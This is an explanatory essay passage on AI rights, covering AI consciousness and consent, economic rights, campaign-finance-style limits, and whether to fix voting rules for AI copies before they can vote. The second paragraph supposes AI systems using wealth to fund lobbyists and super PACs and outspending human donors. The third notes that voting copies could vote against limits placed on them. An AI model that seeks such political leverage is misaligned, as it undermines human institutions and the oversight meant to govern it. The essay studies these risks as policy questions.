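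Salib and Goldstein's argument about incentives and Leo's argument about responsibility do not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. But Leo also says that these systems feel neither joy nor pain, and if that is false, refusing them all rights could do them a serious wrong. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether current or near-future systems are conscious to some degree. They hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it.

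Economic rights could also give AI systems political power, even if they couldn't vote. An AI system with its own money might hire lobbyists or fund a super PAC unless the law forbade it. If Mowshowitz is right that AI systems would be the best investors, they could eventually outspend every human donor, creating a plutocracy of AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman suggest adapting rights such as free speech for very capable AI, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires and companies may spend.

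### Setting rules before the new voters exist

Anyone who wants to limit the votes of copies has a reason to act early, because once copies can vote, they can vote against the limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends starting early to design institutions for the rights of digital beings, so that governments don't have to do it during very rapid change.

However, early rules could be badly wrong. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman are trying to adapt human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights may no longer apply. Giving each mind one vote, for example, makes little sense if minds can merge and separate several times a day.

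Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early. They also think AI could enforce constitutions almost indefinitely, and they note that this could preserve a tyranny as easily as protect a minority. A safer rule might expire after 20 years unless voters renewed it. But if the rule denied votes to copies, they would have no say in whether to renew it.
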